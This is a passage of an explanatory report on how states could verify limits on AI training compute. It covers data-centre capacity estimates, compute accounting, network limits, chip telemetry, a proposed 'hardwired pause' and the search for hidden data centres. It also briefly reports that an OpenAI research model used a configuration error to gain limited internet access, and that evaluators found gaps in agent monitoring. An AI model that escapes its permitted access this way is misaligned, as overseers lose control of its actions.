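| Chip type | GB200 | H100, or Shackelford's chips | 3.9 × 10²⁶ or 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation | 35% | 15% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Run length | 90 days | 165 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Share used for the run | 100% | 5% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

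If every input were at its lowest value in the table, the building would produce 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every input were at its highest, it would produce about 4 × 10²⁷, more than a thousand times as much. The likely range is narrower because unrelated errors partly cancel. Adding the squares of the logarithms, the usual method for independent errors in a product, gives a range of roughly 35-fold from bottom to top. If the analyst knew that the whole building was working on one run, the range would shrink to about sevenfold. These figures are rough because the ranges in the table do not all represent the same level of confidence, and because an analyst who knows when a building opened can usually narrow down the chip type.

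So an outsider cannot estimate precisely how large a run took place in the building, but can much more easily estimate how large a run the building could support. If all the chips worked on one model for 90 days, they would perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP even with every other input at its lowest value. The building could therefore break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but whether it could break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP depends on the chips and the length of the run.

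### Why reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems such as programming tasks, a scoring system rates its answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. To produce the answers, the chips generate text, which is the same work they do when serving customers.

Generating text during reinforcement learning makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic speed, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, although their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. In the Abilene building, 90 days at 5 per cent would produce about 10²⁶ FLOP, a seventh of the pretraining figure. The chips would be just as busy with training, but the developer would use up much less of a limit set in FLOP.

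H100-equivalents may also understate how fast the capacity for this kind of training is growing. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit speed. The higher figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which both matter when a model generates text during training.

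Outsiders know little about how much developers use reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent as much computing as training the base model.

It is also unclear what should count as training compute. Denain and Wu include both pretraining and later training in a model's final run, but they count the generation of artificial training data as other research. Under their definition, the compute used to write a million solutions is part of the run if the model writes them during reinforcement learning, but not if the developer generates and stores them a month earlier. A developer close to a threshold could therefore reduce its official training compute by generating the text in advance, perhaps at another data centre.

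The training text can also come from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Claude generated those answers on chips provided by Anthropic's suppliers, and an outside observer would have counted the work as inference.

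## Checking that declared data centres are not training

An outsider who knows the size of a data centre can work out how large a model it could train, but a limit on training concerns how the owner uses the chips. To check that, inspectors usually need access to the site, its equipment or its staff. How much access they need depends on what the parties have promised.

### Kinds of pause

| Promise | What a verifier must establish | Evidence available from outside |
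|---|---|---|
| Shut down AI clusters | The chips are off | Good for large sites, because heat and power use fall |
| No training run above a threshold | The chips are doing permitted work | Weak, because permitted work also uses power |
| No new chips that can train | Factories make only permitted designs | Some, but inspectors must also enter the factories |
| No research into better training methods | Researchers keep to permitted subjects | Very little |

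A shutdown is the easiest of these to check. Each building at Abilene draws about 147 megawatts when busy, so a thermal image or the utility's meter would show that its owner had switched it off. The rule would have to require owners to cut the power, because an H100 that is on but idle still draws about a fifth of its maximum. Even if the rest of a building were off, 735 of its 50,000 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days at the speed and utilisation assumed in the previous section. They would use about 2.2 megawatts, including cooling, which a meter inside the building would detect but a satellite probably wouldn't.

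A ban on large training runs is much harder to check if it permits inference, because a data centre's power use may hardly change when it switches from inference to training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes such a ban, which would limit training by FLOP thresholds but let people go on using current AI applications. Verifiers would track the chips and check what they were being used for.

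Such a ban may also come too late. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that measures aimed at training matter less once someone has trained a dangerous model, because governments then need to control inference. A shutdown would cover both training and inference.

Limits on computing can also lose their effect if researchers find ways to train the same model with fewer operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore covers how to verify a halt to the research itself. It lists 28 candidate methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, with the caveat that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

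Developers have proposed limits on what a model can do, which inspectors would have to check by testing the model. Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a cap on how far AI may surpass people. They would measure this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used.

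### How much work inspectors must account for

For a data centre that stays open, Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of every job the chips do, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. They then calculate

unverified chip-hours = chips installed × hours − chip-hours of verified work.

If the result is too small for a forbidden run, the owner has kept the promise, at least at that site.

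The building at Abilene provides 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. A 10²⁵ FLOP run needs about 1.6 million of them, or 1.5 per cent, so to rule one out inspectors would have to account for at least 98.5 per cent of the building's chip-hours. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would need 159 million chip-hours, more than the building has, so inspectors could check that limit by counting the chips. Across the campus's eight buildings, the same run would take 18 per cent of the available chip-hours. Rough methods may therefore be enough to check a high threshold, but a low one requires almost complete records.

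*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of methods. It is a working paper from the research institute RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not yet been peer reviewed. It covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of chips used for several months, so the run on 735 chips would fall outside its scope. The table combines its assessment with Scher and Thiergart's.

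| Method | What the owner provides | What inspectors check | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Entry and a list of chips | The chips are there and stay there | Usable now | Location, layout, capacity |
| Power meters | Places for sensors, the job register | Power use fits the declared jobs | Meters exist, but inspectors can't yet predict each job's power use well enough | Timing and scale of work |
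| Re-running samples | Code, data, saved copies of the model | The same work gives the declared result | Needs a computing site that both sides trust | The developer's most valuable secrets |
| Network taps | Access to the links between chips | Traffic fits the declared jobs | Needs further design and testing | Parts of the model and its data |
| Limits on links | Permission to alter the network | Groups of chips cannot train together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Layout, but no code |
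| Chip telemetry | Logs produced by the chips | Which software ran | Some features exist, but not secure enough against a state | Details of software and its use |

### Visits and chip counts

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a government let them in. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, they visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could check a random sample of serial numbers, as in the earlier chip registry example, but would have to switch the machines on to rule out dummies like those in the Supermicro case.

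The parties would also have to decide which sites are too small to inspect. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest site that might join others in a large run. If those chips were B200s, they could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run alone in 13 days, so exempting sites of that size would make a 10²⁵ FLOP limit almost meaningless. Under a 10²⁷ FLOP limit, the same site would need about three and a half years to reach the limit alone, and the main worry would be that it was training jointly with other sites.

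A count tells inspectors how many chip-hours are available. They need other methods to find out how the owner uses them.

### Meters and repeated work

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors re-run some of the declared jobs to check that the declarations are genuine, and then use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the site's activity.

The second step requires them to predict how much power each job should use. If power use were proportional to computing, a 5 per cent error in the prediction at the Abilene building would correspond to 5.4 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better meters would not solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the jobs. Two programs can keep the same chips busy while doing quite different amounts of arithmetic.

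Re-running part of the training is more precise. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model. An inspector can load one copy, repeat the training steps that followed with the same code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two will rarely match exactly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. So the software must follow a fixed order, or inspectors must allow for small differences.

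Inspectors do not need to repeat all the declared work. Suppose the owner divides the building's 108 million chip-hours into blocks of 1,000 and has falsified 1.5 per cent of the blocks to hide a 10²⁵ FLOP run. A random sample of about 200 blocks has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified block. Repeating the work in the sample would take 200,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent of the building's total. The owner would have to hand over a fixed copy of the register before learning which blocks the inspectors had chosen.

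The main obstacle is secrecy. Inspectors need the code, the training data and the model's weights, and to repeat inference they may need customers' private conversations. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the work done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". An American developer would have to believe that China could learn nothing from the machines, and the Chinese side would have to believe that the machines' results were genuine.

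A job can also be what the developer declared and still contribute to forbidden training. Re-running it would confirm that a model generated some text, but not whether the developer later used that text in reinforcement learning. The agreement would have to specify whether such text counts towards the limit, and inspectors would have to trace how the developer used it.

### Watching and limiting the network

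A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. This traffic carries more information about the job than total power use does, because training, unlike inference, requires large groups of chips to keep pooling their results. The traffic also contains pieces of the model, so a sealed device would have to analyse the data on site and pass on only the conclusion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are a family of designs that add a secure processor, which can check a chip's activity and control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable taps and the software to interpret their data as open problems. They also expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware beside the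 chips.

Limiting the links between groups of chips would avoid the need to read any traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Fast links would join the chips within a group, but each group's connection to the outside would have just enough bandwidth for a chatbot's incoming and outgoing text.

Training would send far more data over a group's link than serving does. Suppose a group serves 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at four bytes each. That takes 0.4 megabytes per second, so a link of 1 megabyte per second is more than enough. For training, the groups would have to exchange a proposed change to each weight. With a trillion weights and two bytes per change, one exchange would be 2 terabytes and take 23 days over the same link. A training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

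A single group could still train a model on its own, but a group of 128 B200s would take about 17 months to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Loading a new trillion-weight model over the link would take 23 days, so the owner would probably need inspectors present to open a faster connection for updates.

This looks like the best compromise among the methods that need access, because inspectors can check the cables directly without seeing any code. However, it can hamper honest owners' legitimate work. Video services need far more bandwidth than text services, and many scientific calculations need thousands of chips to work closely together. Developers are also finding ways to train with much less communication between groups of chips, so the parties might have to tighten the limit over time.

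### Reports from the chips

A chip with both secure boot and Confidential Computing could also keep a log of its own activity that its owner could not easily alter. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting software without an approved digital signature. Confidential Computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, protects data while the chip processes it and lets someone elsewhere verify which software is running.

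Baker and colleagues consider this method the most revealing in principle, but with severe security problems. One state's inspectors would have to trust chips designed by another state's companies, and the owner can tamper with the chips because they are in its own building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state, and owners might have to replace older chips.

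Software that classifies a chip's work as training or inference from readings such as power use would have to be extremely accurate. If inspectors tested 1,000 data halls every week and none were training, an error rate of 1 per cent would produce 520 false alarms a year.

### Evidence from staff

A large training run needs engineers, managers and technicians, who know what they are working on. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on such people. These three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. The other three are network taps, features built into chips, and physical sensors such as power meters. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

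Whistleblower programmes and interviews require no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. If 200 people knew about a forbidden run, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. But people in a secret state project would not decide independently. The same loyalty or fear could keep all 200 silent, and a government could choose staff who were unlikely to report.

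### What the proposals' authors doubt

These authors all believe that states could eventually verify rules on AI computing, but they also say that important parts are missing. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, yet they expect that a violator could get around the chip-based, network and sensor layers until research has progressed substantially. They rate satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to the six layers.

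*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its plan requires special verification hardware in each data centre and a separate, mutually verified data centre to analyse the results without revealing secrets.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement needed very soon. They too say that most of their methods need years of research, but they think physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who live at a site and can rewire its network rely less on advanced chip features.

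Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and will accept intrusive visits. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres and insist on secrecy. They also assume that developers can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. An agreement that exempted military computing would be easier to accept but would leave an obvious place to hide a training run.

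The groups overlap, so their shared optimism is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. Scher co-wrote both *Verification for International AI Governance* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Miles Brundage contributed to both Baker's study and Harack's. The draft treaty needs checks on chip use, but Scher and Thiergart themselves write that verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run "appears difficult".

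### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published the working paper behind the proposal, mentioned earlier, to replace training-capable chips with inference-only ones. This "hardwired pause", in which owners would gradually retire their existing chips, is meant to reduce the need for checks on declared data centres. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion article that Mint carried in English, that such a pause could last a decade or more.

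The plan would move much of the checking from thousands of data halls to a few factories. That makes sense, since *The Closing Window* (2026) also concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Some of the factories' equipment is hard to move unnoticed. Eichengreen and colleagues report that the most advanced lithography machine travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

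Inspectors at a factory would have to confirm that each design was inference-only. The clearest case is a chip with an approved model's weights built into its circuits, since its owner cannot change them. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because a better model appears every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. A more flexible chip could still generate the text that reinforcement learning requires, even if it could not update the weights efficiently. Holliday told Nautilus that manufacturers could restrict the chips to approved models, which would help to prevent this. Inspectors would also have to match a finished chip to its design files, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

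Existing chips are a bigger difficulty because, until owners retire them, inspectors must find them and check their use with the methods described above, which Fithian concedes are "still being developed". He argues this is tolerable because a meaningful violation would be huge. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site for four to six months. If those were B200s running at 35 per cent utilisation, they performed roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To go well beyond Astra, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else.

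The point about scale is sound for a pause that only aims to stop models from surpassing today's best, but it is less reassuring about the number of chips available. Estimates for the end of 2025 put China's stock at about 2.8 million H100e and OpenAI's at 1.74 million. These figures do not support Fithian's claim that China has less hardware than OpenAI alone, although OpenAI has expanded since then. A cluster of 100,000 B200s amounts to about 250,000 H100e, or 9 per cent of China's estimated total.

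Fithian also expects paper trails to help inspectors find existing chips. An American business that spends $10 million on computers normally reports them to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. Smugglers and state laboratories have no such reason to report theirs. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might fail without a complete enough census of existing chips.

Better training methods would weaken the plan each year. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. Progress might well be slower during a pause, when researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the planned length of the pause depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that states might be tempted to defect as hiding a run became easier, and that the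 pause could turn today's leading developers into monopolists.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary that predates the working paper, raises a more general objection. It rejects pauses, arguing that nobody can verify frontier capability. That is a serious problem for the limits that Amodei and OpenAI propose, which depend on testing models. A hardwired pause largely avoids this problem, because inspectors can count a factory's chips without knowing how capable any model is.

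### Two company pauses as a test

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Any customer could therefore confirm the suspension by trying to use them. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a pause in training, but outsiders had no comparable way to confirm that training had stopped.

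OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the pause on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

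There appears to be no public evidence from outside OpenAI, such as power readings, satellite images or an inspector's report, that training stopped or restarted on those dates. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had some access to OpenAI's systems, but their review did not cover whether training had stopped. They reported weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents and had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

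Better outside data might not have settled the question. OpenAI could have given the idle chips to customers, and much of reinforcement learning looks like inference. Eleven days is also a short time to observe from space, but one Abilene building could complete about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

Anthropic's postponement has left slightly more evidence. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, though sceptical of Anthropic's motives, accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic disclosed the delay before the original start date in November, and not only in Amodei's essay at the end of that month. But it is evidence only of a decision, and outsiders cannot use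 it to check whether Anthropic is running the postponed training on its chips anyway.

Even a perfect record of Anthropic's power use would be hard to interpret, because smaller research projects have continued and the company can use spare chips to serve customers. Its staff could say more than the power record shows. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following. Many of them presumably know whether the large run has begun. But Anthropic is moving its most sensitive work to highly restricted clusters, which makes theft harder but may leave fewer possible witnesses.

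Amodei's proposed law would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They could compare the planned schedule with the jobs running and report a discrepancy without publishing the company's code. For now, outsiders will have to rely on Anthropic to tell them when the run starts. A start later than January would not contradict the company's statements, since Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough.

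## Finding undeclared computing capacity

Even complete records from every declared data centre would not rule out a training run at an undeclared one. Inspectors know how many chips a declared site has, so they can work out how many chip-hours remain unexplained, but they have no such count for undeclared sites. A search that finds nothing therefore means little unless they know how often their methods miss a site.

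A violator can also choose where to break the rules, so Baker and colleagues rate a verification system by its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent of those in hidden ones. Unless hiding cost too much, a rational violator would build a hidden data centre, and the system's effective detection rate would be about 40 per cent.

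### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Verifiers must therefore keep monitored chips compliant, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They examine whether each task remains possible as the compute threshold falls and fewer chips are enough for a violation.

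To keep monitored chips compliant, verifiers would use the methods from the previous section, such as resident inspectors, power meters and repeated work. If these left too much doubt, verifiers could cut the power to the whole site. A lower threshold would give them more sites to watch and raise the cost, but they could still watch each chip the same way.

New chips come from so few factories that verifiers could follow each chip from the factory until it is installed at a monitored site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. At a low enough threshold, a small secret factory might be able to make adequate chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

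Verifiers cannot switch off hidden chips as a last resort, because they don't know where the chips are. As the threshold falls, sites capable of a violation look more like ordinary buildings, and verifiers have more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They compared eight published proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to keeping monitored chips compliant.

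Their ranking is convincing, but it assumes that governments would use the last resorts. A government that refused to shut down profitable data centres would have to rely on methods for checking chip use, some of which do not work yet. No one has shown that every new chip can be made to go to a monitored site, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. If every new chip did go to a monitored site, verifiers would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began; otherwise they would have to keep searching.

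### Where the 10-megawatt floor comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre that can be detected, if nobody is trying to hide it, is about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. The cooling equipment at smaller data centres does not look unusual.

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
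| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre may occupy only about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

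Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A utility could investigate every customer with a steady load of 10 megawatts, although the list would include paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. But millions of businesses could plausibly draw 0.1 megawatts around the clock.

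The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is much weaker than the reasoning behind it. It comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that Koopmanschap and Barten use to test satellite detection. They report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. But there were only four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the program might be able to recognise some sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

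Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If the sample contained 20 large sites and the program found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms.

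People who look for data centres in images give more cautious estimates, such as the Federation of American Scientists' limit of 50 to 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their floor rests on a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. For now, 10 megawatts is a reasonable guess at the size below which a well-funded search would start to miss sites, though verifiers could still miss some larger ones.

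Deliberate concealment would raise the floor by an unknown amount. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they do not believe verifiers could rule out even a site of that size with full confidence. They also say concealment needs much more study.

### What a site at the floor could train

At 35 per cent utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100e could complete in 90 days

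10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.8 million s ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table compares this site and one ten times larger with known models and with limits from the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied. The estimates for known models come from earlier sections, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is especially rough.

| Training run or limit | Training compute | Time on 10,000 H100e | Time on 100,000 H100e |
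|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposed cap | 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Most powerful systems of 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 17 days | 40 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years 3 months | 12 weeks |
| Highest proposed cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 years 7 months | 5½ months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2–3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 to 14 years | 11 to 16 months |

Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, verifiers would have years to find a hidden site with 10,000 H100e. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have less than two days, and even the shipping container with 100 H100e could exceed the cap in under six months. The lowest cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the detection floor. Inspectors could enforce this rule at sites they knew about, but they would be very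 unlikely to find every cluster that ignored it.

A site of 100,000 H100e is far more worrying because it could match Grok 4's training compute in three months. The doubt that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unresolved therefore matters even for the highest caps.

These times will also shrink, because newer chips fit more computing into a site without making it easier to see. At the rates given earlier, 10 megawatts of IT power could supply about 6,900 H100e if the chips were H100s, 12,100 H100e if they were GB200s, or 26,000 H100e if they were the chips that Epoch expects at Stargate's Shackelford site. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving by about 1.6 times a year.

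Better training methods would shorten the times further. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, as in the earlier example, then after three years a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would need an eighth of that. A 10-megawatt site with the Shackelford chips could then train it in about 80 days. A cap that stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP would permit that run, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap. Each reduction would make hidden sites more dangerous.

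### Counting the chips that are missing

Verifiers can limit how much capacity could be hidden without finding any of it. The calculation is

largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips confirmed at declared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough version of this calculation from Epoch's data, starting with the 4.5 million chips that have no identified owner. Epoch attributes 1.1 million of these to China as a whole and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that verifiers could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million. This last figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it suggests that nobody has secretly assembled a cluster of ten million chips.

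Epoch AI estimates the chip holdings of the largest companies and assigns the rest to a category called "Other", for which it says it has no comprehensive breakdown. A chip that can't be traced to an owner is therefore not necessarily hidden. Even when the owner is known, the chip's location may not be, so an agreement would have to require owners to declare where their chips are and inspectors to check those declarations.

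The subtraction is very sensitive to small errors. To show that fewer than 10,000 H100e were missing from a world total of 20 million, verifiers would have to account for 99.95 per cent of it. Public estimates are much less accurate than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from "Other". The error had inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e, which is 5 per cent of the world total and enough for 100 clusters at the detection floor.

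A chip registry would avoid such errors for new chips, but somebody would still have to trace several years' worth of earlier ones. Owners would also need to prove that they had destroyed the chips they scrapped. Otherwise, they could easily explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it. Because the stock grows so quickly, the same percentage error conceals more chips every year.

Stock accounting can't show where missing chips are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes between catching chips on the way to an undeclared site and finding them once they are there. For the second task, it suggests monitoring who buys the other equipment a data centre needs. It also points out that an owner could hide extra chips inside a declared data centre, either in an area that supposedly has none or in a secret room. Baker and colleagues suggest copying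 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs and visit during construction, when an extra room is much easier to notice.

### Combining weak signals

No single method is likely to establish whether a country has a hidden site. Wasil and colleagues hope that combining several imperfect methods will leave few gaps. A small example shows how much this depends on whether the methods miss the same sites.

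Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a hidden 10-megawatt site. Investigators spend a year studying satellite images, electricity records, equipment purchases and reports from staff, and find nothing. If the site exists, the images had a 40 per cent chance of revealing it and each of the other methods had a 30 per cent chance. For simplicity, assume there are no false alarms.

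If the methods fail independently, the chance that all four would miss a real site is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that a hidden site exists is now

(0.2 × 0.21) ÷ (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 5 per cent.

However, an owner who carefully hides a building from satellites will probably be careful about purchases and staff too. Suppose half of all violators are careless, and satellite images would reveal their sites 70 per cent of the time and each other method would do so 50 per cent of the time. The other half are careful, and each method has only a 10 per cent chance of finding their sites. Each method has the same average success rate as before, but the result is different.

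| Assumption | Chance that all four methods miss a real site | Chance that a site exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Methods fail independently | 21% | 5% |
| Half of violators are careful | 35% | 8% |
| All violators are careful | 66% | 14% |

Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence in compliance as a level a verifier might accept. The search would meet that standard in the first two cases but not in the third. In the mixed case, a site that had escaped all four methods would be about 95 per cent likely to belong to a careful violator, so repeating the search the next year would achieve much less than the first search did. The verifier would do better to add a method that could still detect a violator who had taken precautions against these four.

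Positive clues can also overlap. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, and argue that using both narrows the list of suspects more than either alone. But they list hospitals, hotels and supermarkets both as buildings with similar chillers and as customers with steady power use. Suppose images flag 1,000 of a region's 100,000 buildings for their large chillers, and 5 per cent of all buildings use power steadily. If the two traits were unrelated, checking power records would leave about 50 suspects. If half the flagged buildings used power steadily, it would leave 500. Inspectors might manage to visit 50 buildings, but visiting 500 would be a major diplomatic problem.

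People may be the best source of independent evidence. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three prominent models and found 287 for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. Concealment can also increase the number of people who know, because a violator may need specialist contractors to build something unrecognisable in satellite images.

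A secret project would try to use fewer people, and AI systems that can do engineering work may make that easier. In the earlier whistleblower example, cutting the number of people who knew from 200 to 20 would reduce the chance of at least one report from 87 per cent to 18 per cent. Smaller sites therefore weaken this evidence too, though some chance of a report remains as long as anyone knows about the project.

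### What intelligence services might add

Most of the evidence so far comes from public researchers, and governments can almost certainly see more. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have a lot of proprietary data. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that sites smaller than their floor may be detectable by intelligence agencies. An agency can intercept communications, recruit an employee at an equipment supplier or steal a construction plan. Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be ready in under a year.

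If all violators are careful, adding such a source as an independent method with a 60 per cent chance of success would lower the remaining suspicion from 14 per cent to about 6 per cent. This is a good reason not to treat 10 megawatts as a physical limit on detection.

But it is not clear that the secret methods described publicly can find undeclared computing capacity. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the suspected building, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion. The network traffic most typical of training stays inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective national intelligence is, and the Institute for Progress still recommends that agencies "develop and operationalize" their own means of monitoring AI computing. That wording suggests the institute thinks agencies still have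 work to do, although an outside think tank may not know what they already have.

Intelligence also convinces some parties more easily than others. An agency that learned of a hidden site from an employee might withhold its evidence to protect the source. Its own government might be satisfied while other members of the agreement saw only an accusation. An independent international inspectorate would seem fairer to many states, but it would have no spies or satellites of its own and would depend on what governments chose to share.

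### How much doubt to accept

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks.

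Neither number followed from the science. Suppose instruments could not explain 50 tremors in a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6 per cent chance of including the test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits could have provided certainty. According to War on the Rocks, each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would risk by letting inspectors in.

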